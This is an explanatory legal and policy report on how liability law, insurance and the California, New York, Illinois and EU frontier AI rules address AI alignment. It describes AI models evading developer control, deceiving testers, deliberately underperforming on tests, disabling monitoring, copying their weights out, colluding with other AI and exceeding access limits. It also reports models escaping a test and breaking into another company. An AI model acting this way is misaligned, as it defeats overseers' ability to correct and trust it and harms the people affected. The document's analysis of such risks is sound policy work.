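# How AI alignment requirements enter liability law and insurance

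## How liability and insurance are meant to make developers careful

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend and keeping them under human control. It began as a research problem, and engineers at AI companies and universities still treat it as one, but legislators, plaintiffs' lawyers and insurers have started to write the same aims into rules with financial consequences. An *alignment requirement* is a legal or contractual rule that an AI system behave as intended and stay under human control, or that its developer test for this. For example, a rule might forbid a system to deceive its users or to act outside its assigned task. Many of these rules apply only to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

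An alignment requirement can bind a developer in three ways. A legislature can make it a statutory duty, which a regulator or attorney general enforces with penalties. A court can treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires and judge the developer's conduct against it after an accident. Or an insurer can make it a condition of cover, so that a company that ignores it pays a higher premium, gets no policy or loses its claim. These routes affect one another. A statutory duty gives plaintiffs a standard to cite in lawsuits, and companies buy liability insurance largely because they fear losing lawsuits. The routes differ in who writes the standard and what follows a breach, but it is harder to establish whether they change what developers do.

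The economic reasoning is old. A developer that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while much of the possible harm lands on strangers. Liability moves that cost back onto the developer, which then has a reason to spend on precautions. In the United States this happens mostly through tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability the country's default mechanism for governing frontier AI. It is a default with few decisions behind it. When the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project began in 2024, its reporter, Mark Geistfeld, said that there was not yet enough case law to restate. (The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of American law courts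 often follow.)

### Four grounds for liability

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by falling short of the *standard of care*, the level of precaution that a court expects of a reasonable person or company. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. Suppose a company releases an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, without checking whether it stays within the systems it has permission to use. The agent gets into a hospital's network, disables some equipment and injures a patient. The patient would argue that a reasonable developer would have run the check. She would also have to show that the check would have prevented her injury, which is hard when nobody can trace the model's inner workings. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), a law professor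 at Yale and a reporter on the institute's project, points out that courts often relax this burden of proof when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

Negligence law leaves a gap for misaligned AI because the duty of care covers physical injury but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer has no negligence claim under existing doctrine. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill this gap with what would amount to an alignment requirement, a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

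*Strict liability* is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careful. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Applied to AI, it could mean that the developer of a model able to design new pathogens pays for an outbreak the model made possible, even if the developer's safeguards were the best available. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts will extend strict liability this far on their own, since they have generally refused to hold the sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable for what buyers do with them. He also thinks a general rule of strict liability for AI would be a mistake. A model might teach programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet, and a developer that had to pay for every such theft would have reason to make the model less useful to everybody else.

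Under *product liability*, the maker or seller of a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) lists the defects that AI developers would have to guard against if software is a product: defects in design, defects in manufacture, and inadequate warnings or instructions. A health chatbot that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose might have a design defect if a practicable change in its training would have prevented the error, and a warning defect if nothing told the patient to check with a doctor. Much of this law is less strict than its reputation suggests, because the usual test for a design defect weighs the design's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to negligence. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled, though the first trial court to rule on a chatbot held that it does. Product liability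 also covers only what a company sells or distributes. If an insider steals a model from the developer's servers and kills people with it, Ramakrishnan notes, the victims' families have to rely on negligence instead.

Where the doctrine of *negligence per se* applies, a court treats the breach of a statute as a breach of the duty of care, so the plaintiff need not argue about what a reasonable company would have done. She must belong to the group the legislature meant to protect and have suffered the kind of harm it meant to prevent, and she still has to prove causation. Suppose a statute required developers to test whether an agent can switch off its own monitoring. If a company skipped the test, and the agent switched off its monitoring and damaged a power station, injuring a worker there, the skipped test would settle the question of breach. Courts in some American states treat the violation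 as conclusive proof of breach, while others treat it as raising a presumption of breach or only as evidence of it. A statute can also bar private plaintiffs from using it this way.

Negligence is especially hard to apply to misaligned behaviour, because much of that behaviour is nothing anybody designed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that plaintiffs may find negligence difficult to prove when an agent acts on its own in ways that are hard to predict. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, goes further. By Ramakrishnan's account, Weil argues that if current science can neither predict nor prevent a behaviour, a court cannot point to a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that the careless act may be the release itself. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug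 too harmful for anyone to use, and he expects juries to be unsympathetic to a developer that pleads ignorance of what its model might do. He found no case of dangerously misaligned behaviour in which a developer had tried that defence; each said it had taken reasonable precautions. His doctrinal argument seems stronger than Weil's, but it relies on analogies to cases about drugs and cricket grounds, and the AI cases are few and recent.

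### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat if anyone had told them it was leaking, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Hand reasoned that the owner is liable if the burden *B* of adequate precautions is less than the probability *P* that the barge would break away times the gravity *L* of the resulting injury. The court found it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, so the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

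Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so the useful version of the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the reduction in risk that it buys. Omitting a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *pL*

where *B* is its cost, *p* the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* the loss if the harm occurs.

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million a year on testing and monitoring its agents. Without the programme, there is a 0.4% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $40 million. With it, the chance falls to 0.1% and the expected loss to $10 million. The programme costs $20 million and reduces expected harm by $30 million, so leaving it out is negligent. A second $20 million programme that cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.05% would reduce expected harm by only $5 million, so the developer could leave it out without being negligent.

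The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. If the first programme cut the chance only to 0.25%, it would save $15 million, and a developer that omitted it would not be negligent under the formula. Nobody can tell 0.1% from 0.25% for a disaster that has never happened. *Unsettled Law* (2024) adds that general-purpose systems have so many uses that it is unclear even which precautions to consider. Jurors aren't given the formula anyway. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

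So the argument in court tends to shift to substitutes for the numbers: what other developers do, what an industry standard recommends, what a statute requires, or what the company promised in its *safety framework*, the document in which it publishes how it tests for and limits severe risks. An alignment requirement can therefore matter in a lawsuit even if no law makes it binding. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that developers who follow a recognised standard could use it to defend against a charge of recklessness. A plaintiff can also point to the standard when a developer has ignored it.

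In Ramakrishnan's view, the main weakness of relying on lawsuits is that they may discourage a purely self-interested developer from testing for dangerous behaviour. A company can cite thorough tests as proof of care, but the results may also show that it knew of the danger, and that knowledge exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

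### What an insurer does

Insurers begin with *underwriting*, deciding whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. An insurer turns away applicants it considers reckless and charges the others according to their risk, usually with a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the policyholder pays. It can set conditions, such as requiring an AI agent to pass a certain test before customers use it, and it can monitor the policyholder while the policy runs. After a loss it investigates, and it may refuse the claim if the policyholder broke the terms. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that AI is better suited to this approach than some older technologies were, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find out how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Cristian Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence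 Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, and so has a stake in the matter. He says that he finished the underlying research before he joined and that the company did not pay for it.

Four types of business insurance are relevant to AI losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how three of them, general liability, technology and cyber policies, might pay an AI claim. The fourth, directors and officers cover, is common among large companies of every kind.

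| Line of cover | What it pays for | An AI claim that might fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury and damage to physical property | An agent built into a machine injures a bystander |
| Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) | Clients' losses from faulty technology or services | A coding agent puts a bug into a client's software |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems | An agent opens a security hole or makes a breach worse (few policies would pay for this) |
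| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Shareholders allege that executives hid a known safety problem |

Each policy has a *policy limit*, the most the insurer will pay, and many have a lower cap for each claim. In one of Trout's examples, a company with a cap of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach, and its customers file 50 lawsuits. The insurer owes at most $5 million for the whole event.

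### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also increase harm through *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Higher policy limits leave more room for it. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm only when everything the insurer does to prevent losses, which he calls the regulatory effect, outweighs the moral hazard that the cover creates. He calls that outcome a net regulatory effect.

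He leaves the sizes of these effects open, but the developer from the previous example can illustrate them. Without insurance, it skips the $20 million programme and runs a 0.4% chance of disaster, so expected harm is $40 million. If it then buys a large policy and becomes less careful, the chance rises to 0.5% and expected harm to $50 million. If the insurer instead requires the programme as a condition of cover, the chance might fall to 0.2%, even if the developer is less careful in other ways. Expected harm would then be $20 million, half of what it was without insurance.

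The model also implies that insurers can improve matters only where something already distorts the developer's incentives. If the developer had already taken every precaution worth its cost, insurance would bring no benefit, only moral hazard. One distortion is that a company may be *judgment-proof*, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it might owe and so has too little reason to avoid them. Trout thinks other distortions matter more for the big AI companies. They are racing for market share, each pays in full for safety research that its rivals can copy, and young firms tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. An insurer that covers several developers is better placed to address the research problem, because it gains whenever any of them has fewer accidents. Similarly, when one house on a street is fireproofed, an insurer that covers the whole street gains from the neighbours'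 added safety, while the owner of the house does not.

By this reasoning, insurers add least where a product harms its own buyers, who can take their business elsewhere, and most where a rare catastrophe harms outsiders. Trout's example of such a catastrophe is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Insurers currently offer little cover for losses on that scale, partly because they fear *correlated loss*, in which one cause produces claims under many policies at once. Trout would have governments impose a mandate if the industry does not organise the cover itself.

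Setting the right premium for such a risk is difficult, and a premium that ignores a developer's precautions doesn't reward the developer for taking them. Trout answers that even a crude premium, based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, makes expansion more expensive and so slows the race somewhat. He is replying to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. Part of the difficulty is that a liability insurer pays when a policyholder is liable, and hiring good lawyers can reduce those payouts more cheaply than making a safer product. Trout concedes this and says the only real remedy is for legislators to require more disclosure and assign liability more clearly.

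## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislators passed a bill on liability in 2024 and a bill on disclosure in 2025, and only the disclosure bill became law. The liability bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to keep those models from causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down. The duty of care resembled the one in ordinary negligence law, but a court would not have had to decide whether a developer owed strangers any care, and the attorney general could have enforced the duty without waiting for a victim to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost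 without considering how risky their uses were.

The successor bill, SB 53, dropped the duty of care, and sources explain the change differently. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. The AI Safety Newsletter, in *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law. Wiener told NBC News that SB 1047 had been "more of a liability-focused bill" and that SB 53 was about transparency. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blames lobbying by the technology industry. These explanations are compatible, because after the veto Wiener had good reason to write a bill that the governor's own experts supported and the industry could tolerate.

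In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) approve of California's decision to require AI incident reports. Their doubts about liability insurers rest partly on the lack of good records of AI incidents, which mandatory reporting would start to build. That is a reasonable case for reporting laws in general, but California's SB 53 is a weak example. The state keeps the incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. The law also defines a reportable incident so narrowly that there may be few to publish. Its $1 million cap on penalties applies to each violation of the act's own duties. Schwarcz and Wolff wrongly describe it as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Victims of such a disaster could still sue for their losses under ordinary tort law.

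### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of such models at a handful today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

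Anyone who trains a model of this size is a frontier developer under the act. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of the act's duties and all of its civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has $100 million in revenue must report a serious incident, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

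The central definition is *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
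- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition excludes falls in share prices from property damage. It also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere and lawful activity by the federal government.

Developers must report *critical safety incidents*, which the act defines separately. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. The act does not define *loss of control*, which usually means that a system acts outside the direction of its developer or user in a way they cannot readily correct. The last item, and the only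 one that requires no actual harm, is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Developers must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

These thresholds leave a gap in what developers must report. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control, spreads through other companies' networks and destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone. If the agent did not deceive its developer, the developer probably does not have to report the incident, because the damage is less than $1 billion.

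The act's main requirement is that a large developer write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The act does not prescribe what the developer should decide on any of these topics. If a developer commits in its framework to testing every new agent for attempts to disable monitoring and then skips the test, it has broken the law even if nobody is hurt. Skipping the test would not breach a framework that didn't include that commitment.

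SB 53 therefore imposes a procedural alignment requirement. Developers must explain how they assess and limit the risk that a model will deceive people or escape control, and then do what they said they would, but no clause forbids the deception or escape itself. Developers can change their frameworks without the state's approval. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and it has 30 days after any material change to publish the new version with a justification.

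Other provisions make it harder for developers to conceal problems. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and staff who face retaliation can sue.

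A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

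### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, like California's two bills, moved from a substantive duty to a duty of disclosure. An earlier version, summarised by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled closely on SB 53 (New York State Senate, 2026). It drops the prohibition on deploying unreasonably risky models and cuts the maximum penalties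 to a tenth of their earlier amounts.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes most of its definitions and duties from California. Its main addition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party. The table compares the three laws, which all use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

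| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred |
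| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Private right to sue over a violation | No clause either way, except for retaliation against employees | The act creates none | The act creates none |

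New York gives its regulator broader powers than California does. The new office can write rules, including rules that require further reporting. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they also pay the office's running costs.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer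 must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit would catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but a developer with a weak framework could pass every year by following it. California had no audit mandate in July 2026, though its legislators were considering standards for AI auditors.

These laws apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring point out that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major developer.

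Federal law could still override these state laws (*preemption*), but it does not appear to have done so. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In October 2026 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed all three laws as enacted, and a month later *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, described California as still working out how to implement SB 53. All three states have prepared for federal rules by letting developers meet their incident-reporting duties through a designated federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

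### What a breach would mean in a private lawsuit

A *private right of action* lets an injured person sue over the violation of a statute itself. New York and Illinois both state that their acts create no such right. California's SB 53 has no equivalent sentence, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. The act reserves only the civil penalty to the attorney general. According to an article in the National Law Review, SB 53 nevertheless allows no private suits over non-compliance. A court would probably agree, since the act expressly gives only whistleblowers a right to sue.

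The lack of a private right of action doesn't settle whether a plaintiff could use a breach of the statute to help prove negligence. All three acts preserve existing rights and remedies, so she can still bring an ordinary tort claim. They also provide that their duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other law, so a developer can't defend itself simply by showing that it followed its framework. New York's act adds that a large developer may still argue that someone else, such as a customer who misused the model, was responsible for the harm.

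Negligence per se could let the plaintiff skip the argument about reasonable care, but whether it is available depends partly on the state. New York courts can treat the breach of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. In California, a breach can create a *rebuttable presumption* of negligence, which means the court presumes the defendant was careless unless the defendant disproves it. Illinois courts generally treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

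The wording of the acts would create difficulties for a plaintiff in any of these states. Many of the duties concern paperwork, and a late report or missing web page rarely injures anyone. A plaintiff would have a stronger argument if the developer had failed to follow its safety framework, but the defendant would argue that the legislature set no standard of conduct and only told companies to write their own. Courts have usually treated a company's breach of its internal rules as evidence of carelessness, not proof of it. The defendant could also argue that legislators meant the acts to address catastrophes. If a developer skipped a promised test of whether its agent respects access limits, and the agent then shut down equipment at a clinic and injured one patient, the patient would want to show a jury the skipped test, but a single injury is far below the 50 casualties in the definition.

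The declared purpose of SB 53 offers support to both sides of a dispute over negligence per se. The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", which suggests that the act protects the public's access to information. In the same sentence, it added that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. On balance, a negligence per se claim seems unlikely to succeed except after a mass-casualty event that a promised precaution would have prevented. A broken promise could still be powerful as ordinary evidence, because it would show that the developer knew of the risk, had identified a precaution and considered it practicable. Plaintiffs in AI cases will otherwise struggle to prove these points.

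### What developers have done

According to the findings in both SB 53 and New York's law, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of these frameworks is not evidence that the laws worked. The laws could still have made companies more likely to follow their frameworks. The best-documented test so far of whether they did is a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model released in February 2026.

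Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing a model a few weeks after SB 53 made those commitments binding. OpenAI had classified the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

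OpenAI denied the allegation. In the safety report that accompanied the model, the company said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

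The watchdog has the stronger argument about process, since a company that finds its binding rules ambiguous can clarify them before a release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because a court would have to interpret the framework, decide how much to defer to the company that wrote it, and judge an ability that nobody can measure directly. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. The episode shows that SB 53 gave outsiders a legal basis for complaining about a broken safety commitment, which they could previously only have criticized as hypocrisy.

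Incident reporting has left even less public evidence, because the states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Until these summaries appear, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed, if any.

### Do binding promises lead companies to promise less?

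A law that penalises companies for breaking promises but not for failing to make them could discourage companies from pledging costly precautions. Each pledge adds legal risk, so a company's lawyers may advise it to pledge less. Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy looks at first like an example.

Anthropic first published the policy, its voluntary safety framework, in 2023. In it, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after a disclosure law came into force, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a report by the news site Semafor that month, explained that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company also promised more disclosure, replacing the old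 structure with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

The timing fits this explanation, but most of the other evidence is against it. Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and had described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The duty to comply with one's framework therefore applied most clearly to the Frontier Compliance Framework, while the pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The penalty was also too small to explain much. Pausing a frontier model could cost a developer billions of dollars in lost sales, and a $1 million fine would hardly deter a company willing to break such a pledge.

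Competition explains the new wording better than the law does, because the revised condition is about competitors. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. It said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The law may still have contributed, because both companies could see regulation coming, and a broken pledge might cost far more in a private lawsuit, where the $1 million cap does not apply. A better test would compare how pledges changed at companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold, since only the larger ones must comply with a published framework. Even this comparison would be weak evidence, because there are so few frontier developers.

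The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is more direct evidence of a developer narrowing its safety commitments. In the safety report for that model, OpenAI interpreted an ambiguous part of its framework in the way that required fewer safeguards. It may have been explaining what it had always meant, but outsiders can't easily distinguish that from weakening the commitment, and SB 53 requires a published justification only when a developer materially modifies its framework.

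Anthropic and OpenAI have both since asked for stricter laws. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the largest models for four dangers, including loss of control, with power to block or reverse a release. A legislative analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), contrasts this with Anthropic's position in 2024, when it wanted a testing regime to develop gradually. The request is consistent with competition as the reason for dropping the pause pledge, since a company that won't stop alone may still favour a rule that stops everyone. In August OpenAI urged California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026),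 OpenAI had opposed the law and changed course after its own models escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The breach is a more likely cause of that reversal than OpenAI's seven months of experience under the act.

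## The EU code of practice and the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, sets rules for how developers manage the risks of their models, and the European Commission can fine those that don't comply. The Act gives an injured person no right to damages. For that she needs national liability law, which the revised Product Liability Directive requires member states to extend to software. Each state has to *transpose* the directive, that is, write it into national law. An injured European, like a Californian, would want to know whether a developer's breach of its safety duties helps her case.

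### How the code fills in the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, harming health, safety or society as a whole. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a tenth of California's threshold. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an online guide, estimates that 5 to 15 companies have models above it.

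Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough, when a risk is too high, or how many days a developer has to report an incident. Independent experts therefore drafted a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

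The duties have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

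### Loss of control and deception

The safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the part that deals with alignment. It lists four risks that a signatory must always assess: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SB 53 leaves loss of control undefined, but the chapter defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

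The chapter treats a model's tendencies, or *propensities*, separately from its abilities. A model may be able to lie convincingly but rarely do so unprompted. The propensities that developers must consider include misalignment with human intent, resistance to having its goals changed, collusion with other AI systems, and *lawlessness*, which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. This standard resembles the duty that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to create for developers of agents, but the code only requires developers to treat lawlessness as a possible source of risk.

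*Deception* means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This expressly includes a model recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. That could make a dangerous model look safe, so signatories must use test methods that minimise the problem, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. The chapter also counts AI models among the insiders against whom a developer must secure its systems, since a model might copy its weights to an outside server.

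A signatory has to take these steps:

1. Write a safety framework that is at least state of the art and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. Identify each model's systemic risks before release and describe scenarios in which they could cause harm.
3. Test the model's abilities and propensities, including with open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
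4. Compare the results with risk levels defined in the framework, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable.
5. If it isn't, add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release, with the test results, the reasons for proceeding and a description of how the model is meant to behave.
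7. Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

Independent outside testers normally take part in testing, and a developer that doesn't use them must explain why in its report. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious injury or damage to property. The code would therefore give a developer five days to report an escaped agent that destroyed $900 million worth of data, an incident that SB 53 would probably not cover.

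Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, list both SB 53 and the code as frameworks that address loss of control, but the code requires more. A signatory commits to following its own framework and also to holding back a model whose risks are unacceptable. The second commitment comes closer to a substantive alignment requirement, but the developer still decides what is acceptable. A model that disabled monitoring in 30% of tests could pass if the developer's framework tolerated that. The AI Office could object, however, because signatories have to justify their criteria as well as apply them.

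The code also covers company organisation. For example, the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development. Signatories may still be unsure how to apply this part. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, provides a detailed checklist for the measure on dividing these responsibilities, which it identifies as the one most in need of clarification.

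### What a developer gains by signing

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the Act and says it should give signatories more legal certainty than other methods. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Developers would get stronger protection from a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, a developer that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators must assume it complies with the Act on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The code is meant to serve until such a standard exists, and none appears to exist yet for systemic risk.

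Suppose a model deceived its testers, and the Commission alleged that the tests were inadequate. A developer that had followed the code would have a good argument that they were adequate, but the Commission could reject it without having to rebut a legal presumption. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the tests would be presumed adequate, and the Commission would need evidence to rebut that. Signing the code may still reduce a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account. Neither the code nor a harmonised standard would protect the developer from an injured person's claim.

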